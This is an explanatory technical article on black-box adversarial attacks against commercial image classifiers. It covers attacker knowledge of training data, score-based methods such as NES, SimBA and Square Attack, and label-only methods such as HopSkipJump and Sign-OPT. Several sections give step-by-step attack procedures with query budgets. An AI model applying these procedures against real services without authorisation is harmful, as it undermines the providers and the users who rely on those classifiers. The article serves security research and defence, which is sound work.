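# Black-box attacks on remotely hosted image classifiers: what the attacker needs to know about the training data

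## What the attacker can see and what the attacker may know

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as dog breeds or road signs. Many companies run classifiers on their own servers and sell access to them. A customer uploads an image, and the server returns a class name, often with a confidence score. The company keeps the training images private, as well as the weights, which are the numbers the model learns during training. In a black-box attack, someone tries to change the classifier's answers without seeing inside the model, by altering an image in ways a person would hardly notice. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can inspect all of it.

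An outside attacker can study the classifier's answers, or build a stand-in model and practise attacks on it. The stand-in has to be trained on data, and the attacker rarely has the data that the company used to train the classifier. How much this matters is hard to judge from the literature, because researchers have meant quite different things by "no knowledge of the training data".

### Images, scores and small changes

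An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) write the classifier as a function f from d pixel values to C scores, one for each class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Services usually convert the scores into confidences that add up to one.

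An adversarial example is an image x plus a small change δ that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The perturbation limit ε caps the size of δ. Most researchers cap the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm). With ε = 8/255, each value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most 8, about 3% of the range, and all 150,528 values may change at once. Others cap the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest stay the same. Limits in the two norms are hard to compare. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, while Liu and colleagues report many of their results at an ℓ2 limit of 2.

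An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, which is harder. Researchers normally start from images that the classifier labels correctly, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that fool it. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing the limit on how much the attack may change each image. In tests reported in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey) by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), attacks that nearly always succeeded under a generous limit could drop below 60% success at 8/255.

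Liu and colleagues also work out the smallest successful change. For tiny changes to an image, the scores change almost linearly. Let m be the lead of the correct class over the runner-up, and let w be the gradient of the runner-up's score minus the gradient of the correct class's score. (A gradient is the direction of change to the image that raises a quantity fastest.) The shortest change that closes the lead is then δ = m·w/‖w‖², and its length is m/‖w‖. Anyone who holds the weights can compute both m and w. An outsider can compute m if the service returns confidences for both classes, since the lead equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two confidences. If the service returns only a label, the outsider learns only whether the lead is above zero, and no service returns w.

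An attacker can estimate w by sending many slightly altered copies of the image and observing how the answers change. The attacker can also compute w on their own model, called the surrogate model, and rely on the remote classifier, called the target model, having a similar w. An adversarial example made on one model is said to transfer if it also fools another. Hybrid attacks combine both methods and can need far fewer queries. In one experiment by Suya and colleagues, starting with an attack on four surrogates cut the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117.

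### Four scales for the attacker's position

Suya and colleagues collected 164 attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023, of which 102 had appeared at major security and machine-learning conferences. They grouped the attacks on four scales by what each one assumes about the attacker, whereas earlier surveys had grouped attacks by technique.

An attacker may be able to send images, read the classifier's answers and adjust, or may get no feedback before submitting the final image. An example of the second, harder setting from outside image recognition is malware that must get past a scanner on a victim's machine when its maker cannot query that scanner. Where queries are possible, price, rate limits and the fear of detection usually limit their number, and this limit is called the query budget. An attacker who has an encrypted copy of the model running on local hardware has no such limit.

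The attacker may see one of three levels of detail in the classifier's answer. Label-only access returns only the predicted class, as when a face-matching tool reports a match or a mismatch. Top-k access returns confidences for the k most likely classes, so even k = 1 gives a confidence as well as a label. Full access returns a confidence for every class. Suya and colleagues think commercial services are most likely to offer top-k access. Google's Cloud Vision uses tens of thousands of labels, few of which would interest a customer, and Clarifai returns at most 200.

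Data quality means how much the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training data. The overlap can be absent, partial or complete. It is judged by the populations the images come from, so two collections with the same source population and class list overlap completely even if they share no images. Overlap is partial when the images or labels partly coincide. In a blog post about the survey, Suri and Suya place real services closest to the no-overlap setting, since providers tend to keep their training data secret.

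Data quantity has only two levels, enough to train a useful model and too little. Suya and colleagues suggest that an attacker might count the data as enough if a surrogate trained on it comes within some percentage of the target's accuracy, but they don't specify the percentage, which causes problems later.

Pretrained models complicate both data scales, quantity and quality. Anyone can download a trained classifier, often one trained on ImageNet, a public collection with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The attacker may have no images, but the model's gradients still depend on the images it was trained on, so the attacker benefits if the target was trained on similar ones. The survey records the quantity of such an attacker's data as zero and bases the quality on the downloaded model's training data. An attacker who has no images but uses an ImageNet model against a target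 also trained on ImageNet therefore counts as having complete overlap.

### The empty cells

Combining the scales gives a grid of 24 cells. The numbers below show how many works Suya and colleagues cite in each cell. A few works appear in more than one.

| Overlap with the target's data | Amount of data | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little or none | 14 | 22 | 1 | 27 |
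| None | Plentiful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | Little or none | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial | Plentiful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete | Little or none | 60 | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Complete | Plentiful | 16 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Research is concentrated at the two ends. The largest cell, with 60 works, covers attackers who send no queries and hold little or no data, but whose surrogates (nearly always downloaded) were trained on the same data as the target. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) also criticize this overlap in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*. They list 18 published techniques and find that almost all were tested with surrogates that shared both training data and class labels with the target. At the other end are query attacks that use no data. The survey puts these under "no overlap" for convenience, though they have no data that could overlap.

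Half of the grid is empty, and eight of the twelve empty cells describe an attacker who has plenty of images, but of a different kind from the classifier's training data. Suya and colleagues call this "perhaps the most relevant practical scenario". An attacker can rarely sample from a company's private collection but can easily gather many roughly similar images from the internet. Their example is an attacker who has ImageNet and targets a medical image classifier.

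Some of the emptiness in the grid comes from how the survey classifies attacks. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on the whole ImageNet training set to produce adversarial examples, then used it against classifiers of bird species, car models and aircraft without sending a query. This is a clear case of plentiful, mismatched data. The survey lists it under little or no data because it assumes that attacks with a pretrained surrogate use no other data, but this one does. For attackers who cannot send queries, the gap was therefore already narrower in 2023 than the grid suggests, though the zeros in the query columns are unaffected.

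### What "knowing the data" can mean

Overlap is a coarse measure, because knowledge of the training data has several parts and an attacker can have one without the others.

The cheapest part is the kind of image: outdoor photographs, chest X-rays, passport portraits. A service's own advertising usually gives this away. Next comes the list of classes. Some providers publish theirs; where they do not, the attacker discovers class names one answer at a time. The list matters even for attackers who send no queries. When Jalwana and colleagues kept three surrogate architectures fixed and raised the number of classes from 2 to 14 to 24, the average accuracy drop on the target models rose from 34% to 40% to 54%. (With four architectures the pattern was less tidy, and in one set 14 classes did slightly better than 24.)

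The third part is sample images, which are new images, not used by the provider, of the same kind and classes. The last part is the exact files in the training set. An attacker who has these files and their labels also has the other three parts. An attacker with only the class list could collect samples, but the camera angles, backgrounds and labelling habits would differ from the provider's in ways that are hard to check.

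The survey's scale groups some of these cases together. Partial overlap covers both an attacker with the right pictures but the wrong labels and one with the right labels but the wrong pictures. Complete overlap covers both the training set and a fresh sample from the same population. *SoK* (2026), on colluding adversaries in machine learning pipelines, instead defines "no overlap" as the case where the attacker knows the underlying distribution and draws fresh samples from it, which Suya and colleagues would call complete overlap. Two papers can therefore both report an attack "without overlap" even though one attacker has an excellent substitute for the training set and the other has only unrelated photos.

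*Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) avoids the collision by naming two separate resources, part of the real training set and a "shadow" set from the same distribution. The survey *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) distinguishes cross-dataset transfer, where the surrogate and target learned from different data distributions, from cross-domain transfer, where the task and the meaning of the classes also differ. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), which concerns detectors of AI-generated images, treats the source of the target's training data and the target's detection method as separate unknowns, since an attacker may know one but not the other.

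### Work since the survey

The closest match from the survey's own year is *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), in which Alecci, Conti and colleagues wanted to test commercial classifiers but had no idea what to train a surrogate on. They built a pair of datasets for each of three tasks (cats and dogs, men and women, bicycles and motorbikes), one from Bing's image search and the other from Google's, with 10,000 pictures in each dataset. One dataset represented the victim's training data and the other the attacker's. The attacker therefore had plentiful data that partly overlapped with the victim's, with the same classes and the same kind of picture but a different source. Attacks did much worse when the surrogate and target had different architectures, and were less affected when only the source of the images differed. But the tasks were easy to set up and had only two classes each, and the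 search for attack settings allowed changes of up to 0.3 of the pixel range, more than nine times 8/255.

Jalwana and colleagues came closer to a realistic target. Their crawler gathered about 2 million images for the ImageNet class names from Flickr, Google and similar services. They cleaned a subset of the classes by hand and trained surrogates on it, using roughly 1,000 images per class. Some surrogates had 25 classes, ten of them absent from ImageNet. They then trained a network to fool the surrogates and used its perturbations against three ImageNet classifiers. Perturbations made with the best group of four surrogates cut the classifiers' accuracy by 61% on average, compared with 72% when the same four architectures were downloaded already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

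Eleven points is a modest loss for an attacker without the training set. The figure slightly understates the loss, because the attack was scored on six classes, all of which the attackers had trained for. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the images, because the class list changed along with them. Still, the experiment clearly belongs in the cell for plentiful data, partial overlap and no queries. In a short extension, which belongs in the label-only cell, the attackers trained two-class surrogates on the target's labels for 10,000 specially blended images per class. This improved the attack by 5.1% over the version without queries.

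Liu and colleagues used unrelated images to improve query attacks. These attacks estimate w by trying random directions, most of which are useless in a space of 150,000 dimensions. Their attacker runs a few thousand unrelated images through a downloaded model, collects the gradients, and trains a small autoencoder network to compress them. The attack then draws its trial directions only from the compressed space. In the strictest test, the target was a bird classifier that returned only labels and had been trained from scratch to rule out any influence from ImageNet. HopSkipJump, an established label-only attack, needed a median ℓ2 change of 1.81. Adding an autoencoder trained on gradients from 9,000 ImageNet images reduced this to 0.58, and using 1,000 images reduced it to 0.72. Even photographs of celebrities' faces reduced it to between 0.75 and 0.77. The attack improved when the share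 of bird classes in the attacker's images rose from zero to 30%, but it comfortably beat the original HopSkipJump even at zero.

Whether this fills an empty cell depends on the boundary between little and plentiful data, which the survey does not specify. Liu and colleagues describe the attacker's images as limited in size, which would put their work in the cells for little data. But Suya and colleagues define plentiful data as enough to train decent models, including generative ones, and an autoencoder that reduces the required change by two thirds seems to qualify. On either reading, Liu and colleagues did not test the attacker Suya and colleagues had in mind, who trains a full surrogate on many mismatched images and then refines the attack with queries.

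*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026), a recent benchmark of detectors of manipulated faces, does not fill the gap, because its attackers had the defender's training data. Every surrogate and every target learned from the same collection, FaceForensics++. In the "cross-dataset" conditions, where the strongest attack had reported success rates of 65% to 67%, only the test images came from elsewhere. These results therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that attackers do not need access to the defender's data distribution.

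### Three attackers on the scales

Suppose that a service identifies 200 species of bird from photographs, and that three people want it to name the wrong one.

Ana knows that the service was trained on a public collection, and she has a copy. Her altered picture will reach the service once, in somebody else's upload, and she will never see the answer. Her case is complete overlap, plentiful data and no queries, and that cell contains 16 works. She can train surrogates on the same data as the target, so her species names will match the target's.

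Boris has an account, a budget of 5,000 queries and no pictures of birds. The service returns only a species name, so his situation is the one studied in the 22 label-only works that use no data. If he downloads an ImageNet classifier, he still has no pictures, but he is now classified under the survey's rule as having little data with partial overlap, because ImageNet includes some birds. As of 2023, no work matched this situation. By 2026, he could add a thousand photographs of almost anything and use the method of Liu and colleagues.

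Chen read the species list on the service's help page and then collected 200,000 bird photographs from public websites. He knows the kind of image and the classes and has plenty of samples, but he doesn't know which pictures the company trained on. The service returns its five most likely classes with confidence scores. His position is not unusual, but the cell for partial overlap, plentiful data and top-k scores contains no work. Jalwana and colleagues have tested roughly what he could do without queries, and a little of what he could do with labels. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues tested top-k answers. For now, Chen might do best to ignore the confidence scores, since the top-k attack that Suya and colleagues built for their survey mostly did worse than one that uses only the label.

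## Attacks that use only the returned scores

When a service returns full scores, an attacker can see after every query how far the correct class still leads the runner-up. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, defines a successful attack as one that brings that lead below zero within the perturbation limit and the query budget.

An attacker who holds the weights can do this by projected gradient descent. They compute the gradient of the lead, change the image slightly in the opposite direction, move any value that has passed the limit back to it, and repeat. An attacker without the weights can run the same procedure on an estimated gradient, and much of the research on score attacks aims to get a usable estimate from fewer queries.

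### One value at a time

The plainest method changes one colour value of one pixel. The attacker raises it by a small amount h and sends the image, lowers it by h and sends that, then divides the difference in the lead by 2h:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the lead, and eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. The result, called a finite difference, is the slope for a single value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, and one full gradient takes 301,056 queries. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) gives the price of Google's image service as $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At that rate one gradient costs about $450, and an attack can take hundreds of steps.

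*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made finite differences workable by estimating only part of the gradient at a time. The name stands for zeroth-order optimization, which uses only the values of a function, not its slopes. The attack picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, adjusts them, and repeats the process with a new random selection. It can also search for the change on a coarse grid of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge the result to fit the image, which leaves only 3,072 unknowns. One class's lead over another has to be measured in logarithms, because a well-trained classifier often puts nearly all its confidence on one class and the raw scores barely change.

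On 150 ImageNet pictures, ZOO fooled the standard classifier Inception v3 in 88.9% of cases, with a limit of 1,500 rounds, or up to 384,000 queries, per image. In a harder test, Chen and colleagues got the classifier to label a picture of a bagel as a grand piano, after the untargeted attack had failed on the same picture. This took 15,227 rounds, or roughly 3.9 million queries. The method also needs very fine control of the input. Their h was 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fortieth of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file.

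### Random directions

An attacker can instead change all the values at once, following a random pattern u, and see how the lead responds. If it falls, u points roughly the right way; if it rises, the opposite of u does. Repeating this for q patterns and averaging them, each weighted by the response, gives the random gradient-free estimate:

ĝ = (1/q) · Σᵢ [(f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x)) / σ] · uᵢ

The small number σ sets the size of the trial change. One estimate takes q + 1 queries, because all the trials share the starting image. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, use this formula as the base for a hybrid attack that mixes in a surrogate's gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, use a close relative, natural evolution strategies (NES). NES tries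 each pattern in both directions, at two queries per pattern:

ĝ = (1/2qσ) · Σᵢ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

How close does such an estimate come to the true gradient g? Suppose that the q patterns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles, and that σ is tiny. The response to each pattern is then uᵢ·g, so apart from a constant factor the estimate is

ĝ = Σᵢ (uᵢ·g) uᵢ

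This is the part of g that lies in the directions tested. Multiplying it by g gives ĝ·g = Σᵢ (uᵢ·g)². The squared length ‖ĝ‖² comes to the same sum, because the patterns are at right angles. The squared cosine between estimate and gradient is therefore

cos² = (ĝ·g)² / (‖ĝ‖²‖g‖²) = Σᵢ (uᵢ·g)² / ‖g‖²

If the attacker went on to test a complete set of d orthonormal patterns, these terms would add up to exactly 1, by Pythagoras's theorem. Each term has an expected value of 1/d because the patterns are random and all directions are equally likely. With q patterns, the expected squared cosine is therefore q/d.

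For q = 200 and d = 150,528, q/d is 0.0013 and the cosine is about 0.036. This puts the estimate about 88 degrees from the true gradient, where 90 degrees would mean no information. Since the cosine grows only with the square root of q, reaching 0.5 would take 37,632 patterns. Attackers normally draw their patterns independently, without making them orthogonal, but this hardly matters in so many dimensions. For independent patterns, a theorem by Cheng and colleagues leads to q/(d + q − 1) instead of q/d, which gives the same cosine to three decimal places.

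The derivation also holds for q single pixel values chosen at random, so random patterns provide no more information per direction than ZOO's finite differences. But their estimate covers the whole image, so under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker can move every value by a full step at once, whereas ZOO moves 128.

### Why a poor estimate is enough

A cosine of 0.036 is small but reliably positive, because ĝ·g is a sum of squares. A short enough step against the estimate therefore always lowers the lead, while an untested random step would raise it half the time. However, the attacker has to travel about 27 times as far as someone who follows the true gradient.

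Perturbation limits often allow a change that large. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, an attacker with the weights needed an average ℓ2 change of only 0.37. Inception's images are larger, with 268,203 values. Changing each value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 16. For images of this size, 200 patterns give a cosine of 0.027, so the attacker would need a change of about 14, which is below 16. This assumes that the lead falls at a steady rate over the whole distance, which it won't do exactly.

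Progress also accumulates over steps, because the gradient changes slowly as the image changes. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, measured a cosine of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive steps of an NES attack. Each step tests new patterns, so the errors in the gradient estimates tend to cancel while the correct part builds up. If the gradient stayed fixed, 50 steps with 200 patterns each would amount to one estimate from 10,000 patterns, which would have a cosine of 0.26 with the true gradient.

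The same paper reports a direct test of how much error an attack can tolerate. The researchers took the signs of the true gradient, kept a random 20% of them and replaced the rest with random signs. A single step of 0.05 in the resulting direction fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 images, so an attack can work even when most of the gradient is noise. But about 60% of the signs were correct in that experiment, counting those that matched by chance, compared with perhaps 51% for an estimate from 200 patterns. The result therefore doesn't show that 200 patterns would be enough for a one-step attack.

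In the NES experiments, a targeted attack on Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 succeeded for 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is about 2% of the queries needed to estimate one full gradient by finite differences at this image size.

*Prior Convictions* also proves that, in this setting, NES is close to the best possible estimator if the gradient could be any vector. An attacker has to know something about the gradient in advance to do much better.

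### What photographs have in common

Some of what the attacker needs to know about the training data is available to anyone. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, and Ilyas and colleagues found that neighbouring values of the gradient are similar too. They divided the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet pictures into square tiles and replaced each tile with its average. The averaged gradients still pointed in much the same direction as the originals, even with large tiles.

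Suppose that the attacker draws random patterns only from a smaller space with d′ dimensions, and that a share β² of the gradient's squared length lies in that space. The derivation that gave q/d then gives an expected squared cosine of β²·q/d′. Tiles of 4 by 4 pixels reduce the number of dimensions from 150,528 to 9,408, a factor of 16, so they raise this value whenever β is above one quarter. If β were 0.6, 200 patterns would give a cosine of 0.087, more than twice the value without tiles.

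Ilyas and colleagues built an attack called Bandits on this observation. Its method comes from bandit problems, in which a player learns from the result of each move. The attacker keeps a running estimate of the gradient in tiled form, corrects it with two queries, moves the image a little, and carries the estimate over to the next step. In an untargeted ℓ∞ attack on Inception v3 with a cap of 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images and averaged 1,735 queries when it succeeded. Bandits failed on 4.6% and averaged 1,117. These averages understate the improvement, because the Bandits average includes difficult images on which NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits averaged 703 queries.

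In SimBA, the attack in Guo and colleagues' paper, the attacker picks a direction from an orthonormal set and adds a fixed amount of it to the image, without estimating a gradient. If the confidence in the correct class falls, the change stays. Otherwise, the attacker tries subtracting the same amount, and permanently discards the direction if that also fails. This takes fewer than 1.5 queries per direction on average. Because the directions are orthogonal, T steps of size 0.2 change the image by at most 0.2·√T in ℓ2 norm.

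The directions can be single pixel values or low-frequency patterns, which are waves that vary slowly across the image. Adding or subtracting a low-frequency pattern lowered the confidence 98% of the time, compared with 73% for single pixel values. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, an untargeted attack took a median of 944 queries with single pixel values and 582 with low-frequency patterns.

Some images have no adversarial example that the attacker can reach with smooth, low-frequency patterns. In targeted attacks, restricting the search to these patterns cut the median from 7,038 queries to 4,854, but the attack still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries. Searching over single pixel values eventually succeeded on every image. Any attacker who searches a smaller space takes this risk, so ZOO and SimBA both widen the space when progress stops.

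### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) goes furthest in using image structure. It is a random search in which the attacker proposes a change, keeps it if the lead falls and otherwise discards it. For an ℓ∞ limit of ε, it works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each of the three colours up or down by ε at random, and send the result.
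2. Choose the size of a square. It starts at 5% of the image's area, or 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224.
3. Put the square at a random position and choose at random, for each colour, whether to go up or down. Set every pixel in the square to its original value plus or minus ε accordingly.
4. Send the new image. If the lead has fallen, keep the change; if not, go back to the previous version.
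5. Stop as soon as the label changes. Otherwise return to step 2.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 rounds, which reduces the side from 50 pixels to 3. Every pixel value is always changed by as much as the limit allows, except for values close to pure black or white. This suits ℓ∞ attacks, where successful changes tend to use the full ±ε almost everywhere.

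The argument for squares is based on how convolutional networks process images. Their first layer slides small square filters across the image, and a filter responds most when the change covers it completely. Suppose the filters measure 3 by 3 pixels and the attacker may alter 36 pixels. A 6 by 6 square completely covers 16 filter positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle covers 14, and a 2 by 18 strip covers none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a shape as close as possible to a square always completely covers the most positions. The argument concerns only the first layer, but their experiments support it. The table shows their results for different versions of the attack against ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.05. Every version eventually succeeded on all the images.

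| Shape of each change | Up or down | Starting image | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Separate for every value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One choice per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Separate for every value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One choice per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One choice per colour | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
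| Square | One choice per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The median attack took 11 queries, far fewer than an NES attacker needs for one estimate from 200 patterns. Bandits needed 727 queries on average against the same network. Inception v3 was harder to attack, with a mean of 197 queries, a median of 24 and a failure rate of 0.3%. Against VGG-16, the median was 1 query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images.

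These counts come from favourable conditions. They leave out failed attacks and images that the target had already misclassified, and the limit of 0.05 is about 1.6 times 8/255. They also do not carry over to ℓ2 limits, where an attacker has to change one part of the image less in order to change another part more. With an ℓ2 limit of 5, Square Attack averaged 616 queries on ResNet-50 and SimBA averaged 582, but SimBA failed on 12.7% of images, compared with 0.7% for Square Attack. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, adds that Square Attack's performance can vary considerably between architectures and that random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks.

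Random search can outperform gradient descent with full access to the weights, because some defended classifiers have gradients that are misleading or nearly flat. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested one such classifier of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 limit of 2.5. Gradient descent with full access and 100 restarts reduced its accuracy to 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack, with 10,000 queries and no access to the weights, reduced it to 2.4%.

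### What the attacker needs to know about the training data

For an untargeted attack with full scores, the attacker needs one image that the target classifies correctly, which they can check with a single query. They don't need a list of classes, because the result of that query shows which class the altered image must avoid. They also don't need training images or any other images of the same kind.

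Targeted attacks require slightly more knowledge. The attacker must know that the target class exists and must be able to see its score, which a service that returns only the top few classes will usually omit. To avoid this problem, Ilyas and colleagues started from an image of the target class in the NES paper. They gradually changed it towards the original image, using NES to keep the target class among the returned classes. When the service returned only the top class and its score, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. Restricting the scores therefore meant that the attacker needed about four times as many queries, as well as an image of the target class.

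The assumptions about smoothness and square patches concern photographs and convolutional networks in general, so they contain nothing specific to the target's training set. Still, researchers developed and mainly tested these attacks on ImageNet classifiers. They also tuned the step sizes and other settings of NES and Bandits on such models, which an attacker facing an unfamiliar service couldn't do without using queries. Square Attack has less of this problem because its only setting, the initial size of the squares, was the same for all three ImageNet networks. The evidence that training data is unnecessary is therefore strong for everyday photographs but weaker for chest X-rays or satellite images. Neighbouring pixels are also alike in those images, but none of these papers measured how much that helps.

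### Score attacks in 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), a paper about a defence, describes random-direction estimates and random search as widely used. It considers score attacks generally stronger than label-only ones. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), also about a defence, says score attacks need dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. It calls Square Attack, published six years earlier, very powerful, and names BruSLe (2024) as the state of the art among attacks that alter only a few pixels.

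*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) went back to changing one pixel at a time. Each of a pixel's three colours can go up or down by ε, which makes eight combinations. The attacker sends all eight, keeps the best one if it lowers the lead, and moves on to the next pixel. A full pass over an image of 224 by 224 pixels would take 401,408 queries, more than a finite-difference gradient, so the order matters a great deal. GreedyPixel uses a surrogate only to choose this order, starting with the pixels where the surrogate's gradient is largest.

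This design makes it possible to measure what the surrogate contributes. With a limit of 4/255 and 20,000 queries, enough for 2,500 pixels or 5% of the image, GreedyPixel fooled ResNet-50 on 60.0% of ImageNet pictures when it used the best surrogate to order the pixels. Two other surrogates gave 59.2% and 57.6%, and a random order with no surrogate gave 54.9%. When Wang and colleagues took the order from the target's own gradient, success rose to 86.1%, a gain of 31 percentage points over random order, compared with five for the best surrogate. Raising the limit to 100,000 queries per image helped far more than a surrogate did, bringing the success rate to 98.1%.

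Wang and colleagues call GreedyPixel the strongest black-box attack to date, but they left Square Attack out of their experiments. The published figures for the two are hard to compare because Square Attack's limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel is more than three times GreedyPixel's limit of 4/255. GreedyPixel's average of 13,152 queries also appears to include failed attempts, judging by how it grows with the query budget. With the extra queries, GreedyPixel produces a change that is very hard to see. Without any limit on how far a pixel may change, it succeeded on 99.9% of images with an average of 980 queries. BruSLe reached 98.0% with 913 queries while altering only about 50 pixels.

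*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step, and allows 360 or 720 queries per image. In a small simulation in the paper, an attack that estimated the gradient from eight queries per step succeeded in only 10% of runs, because every denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class. An attack that followed a surrogate's gradient instead succeeded in 29%. A diffusion model also has to be trained on images, so an attacker who uses one still relies on data, though not necessarily data like the target's.

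## Attacks that use only the returned label

An attacker with label-only access learns only whether the correct class still ranks first. Suppose that a bird classifier scores "robin" 3 points above the next class, and a small change to the photograph lowers that lead to 2.9. An attacker who sees scores would notice the drop and keep the change, but one who sees only labels gets "robin" both times. For changes this small, the finite difference is zero in every direction, so the attacker cannot use it to estimate a gradient.

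The exception is the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where the lead is exactly zero and the label flips. Even a tiny change to an image on this surface moves it to one side or the other, so the returned label shows whether the change raised or lowered the lead. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) say in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that label-only attacks are hard because the search has to stay in a narrow region around the boundary.

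An attacker can easily reach the decision boundary by accepting a large change at first. They take any image that the classifier labels differently from the original and blend the two in different proportions to find where the label changes. Most label-only attacks therefore start with an obvious change that works and use their queries to make it smaller.

It is unclear how many services return only the label. Xu and colleagues write that cloud vision services often do, but they don't name any. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) agree with Suya and colleagues that vision services often return top-k scores. Label-only access is probably the hardest case for an attacker who can query the service, rather than the usual one.

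### Walking along the boundary

Boundary Attack, published in 2018, starts from a wrongly classified image and takes random steps along the decision boundary towards the original image. It keeps a step if the label is still wrong. Xu and colleagues criticize it for relying almost entirely on random sampling and ignoring what earlier queries revealed.

HopSkipJump (2020) uses the answers to work out which way the boundary faces. One step goes as follows.

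1. Find the boundary by binary search. Send the image halfway between the original and the wrongly classified one. If its label is wrong, it becomes the new far end of the search; if its label is correct, it becomes the new near end. Each query halves the gap, so if the two images start 100 apart in ℓ2 norm, ten queries locate the boundary to within 0.1.
2. Add N small random patterns to the boundary image, one at a time, and send each result. Score a pattern +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct.
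3. Average the patterns, weighted by these scores. The result estimates the boundary's normal, the direction that leads most directly into the wrongly classified region.
4. Move in that direction, check that the label is still wrong, and search back towards the original for a new boundary point.

With φ for the score of +1 or −1, x_b for the boundary image and σ for the size of the trial change, the estimate in the third step is

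n̂ = (1/N) · Σₖ φ(x_b + σuₖ) · uₖ

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies the same idea to the inputs of an image generator instead of to pixels. With 200 patterns, each step takes a little over 210 queries, nearly all of them to estimate the normal to the decision boundary.

An accurate estimate of the normal lets the attacker get closer to the original with each step. Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is 10 units from the original, but the attacker is at a boundary point 100 units away. If they move 30 units along the exact normal and then search back towards the original, they reach the boundary 27 units from it. For a 224 by 224 image, an estimate from 200 patterns has a cosine of only about 0.029 with the exact normal. Moving 30 units along this estimate and searching back reduces the distance only to about 96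 units.

### Measuring the distance along a ray

Ray methods look for the best direction in which to leave the original image. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, define the distance to a wrong label in direction θ as

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λ·θ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label

In a targeted attack, a point counts as misclassified only if the classifier returns the target class. If no point in direction θ qualifies, the distance g(θ) is infinite. The attacker wants the θ with the smallest g(θ).

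The label changes abruptly at the decision boundary, but the distance to the boundary, g, usually changes smoothly with the search direction. The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient of g and adjust the direction to reduce the distance. OPT (2019) does this with finite differences. The method needs many queries because each value of g requires a binary search. At ten queries per search, testing 200 directions takes 2,000 queries.

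Sign-OPT (2020) reduces the number of queries to one per direction by checking only whether the distance to the boundary has grown or shrunk.

1. Tilt the direction slightly by adding a small random pattern σu to θ.
2. Go exactly 20 in the new direction and send the image found there. If its label is wrong, the boundary is now no more than 20 away, so the tilt helped and scores −1. If its label is still correct, the tilt scores +1.
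3. Repeat with other patterns, and add them all up, each multiplied by its score. The sum v estimates the gradient of g.
4. Turn θ in the direction of −v, use a few queries to choose how far, and measure the new distance by binary search.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 200 as the typical number of patterns. If each step takes another 20 queries to choose the step length and measure the new distance, a budget of 10,000 queries allows about 45 steps.

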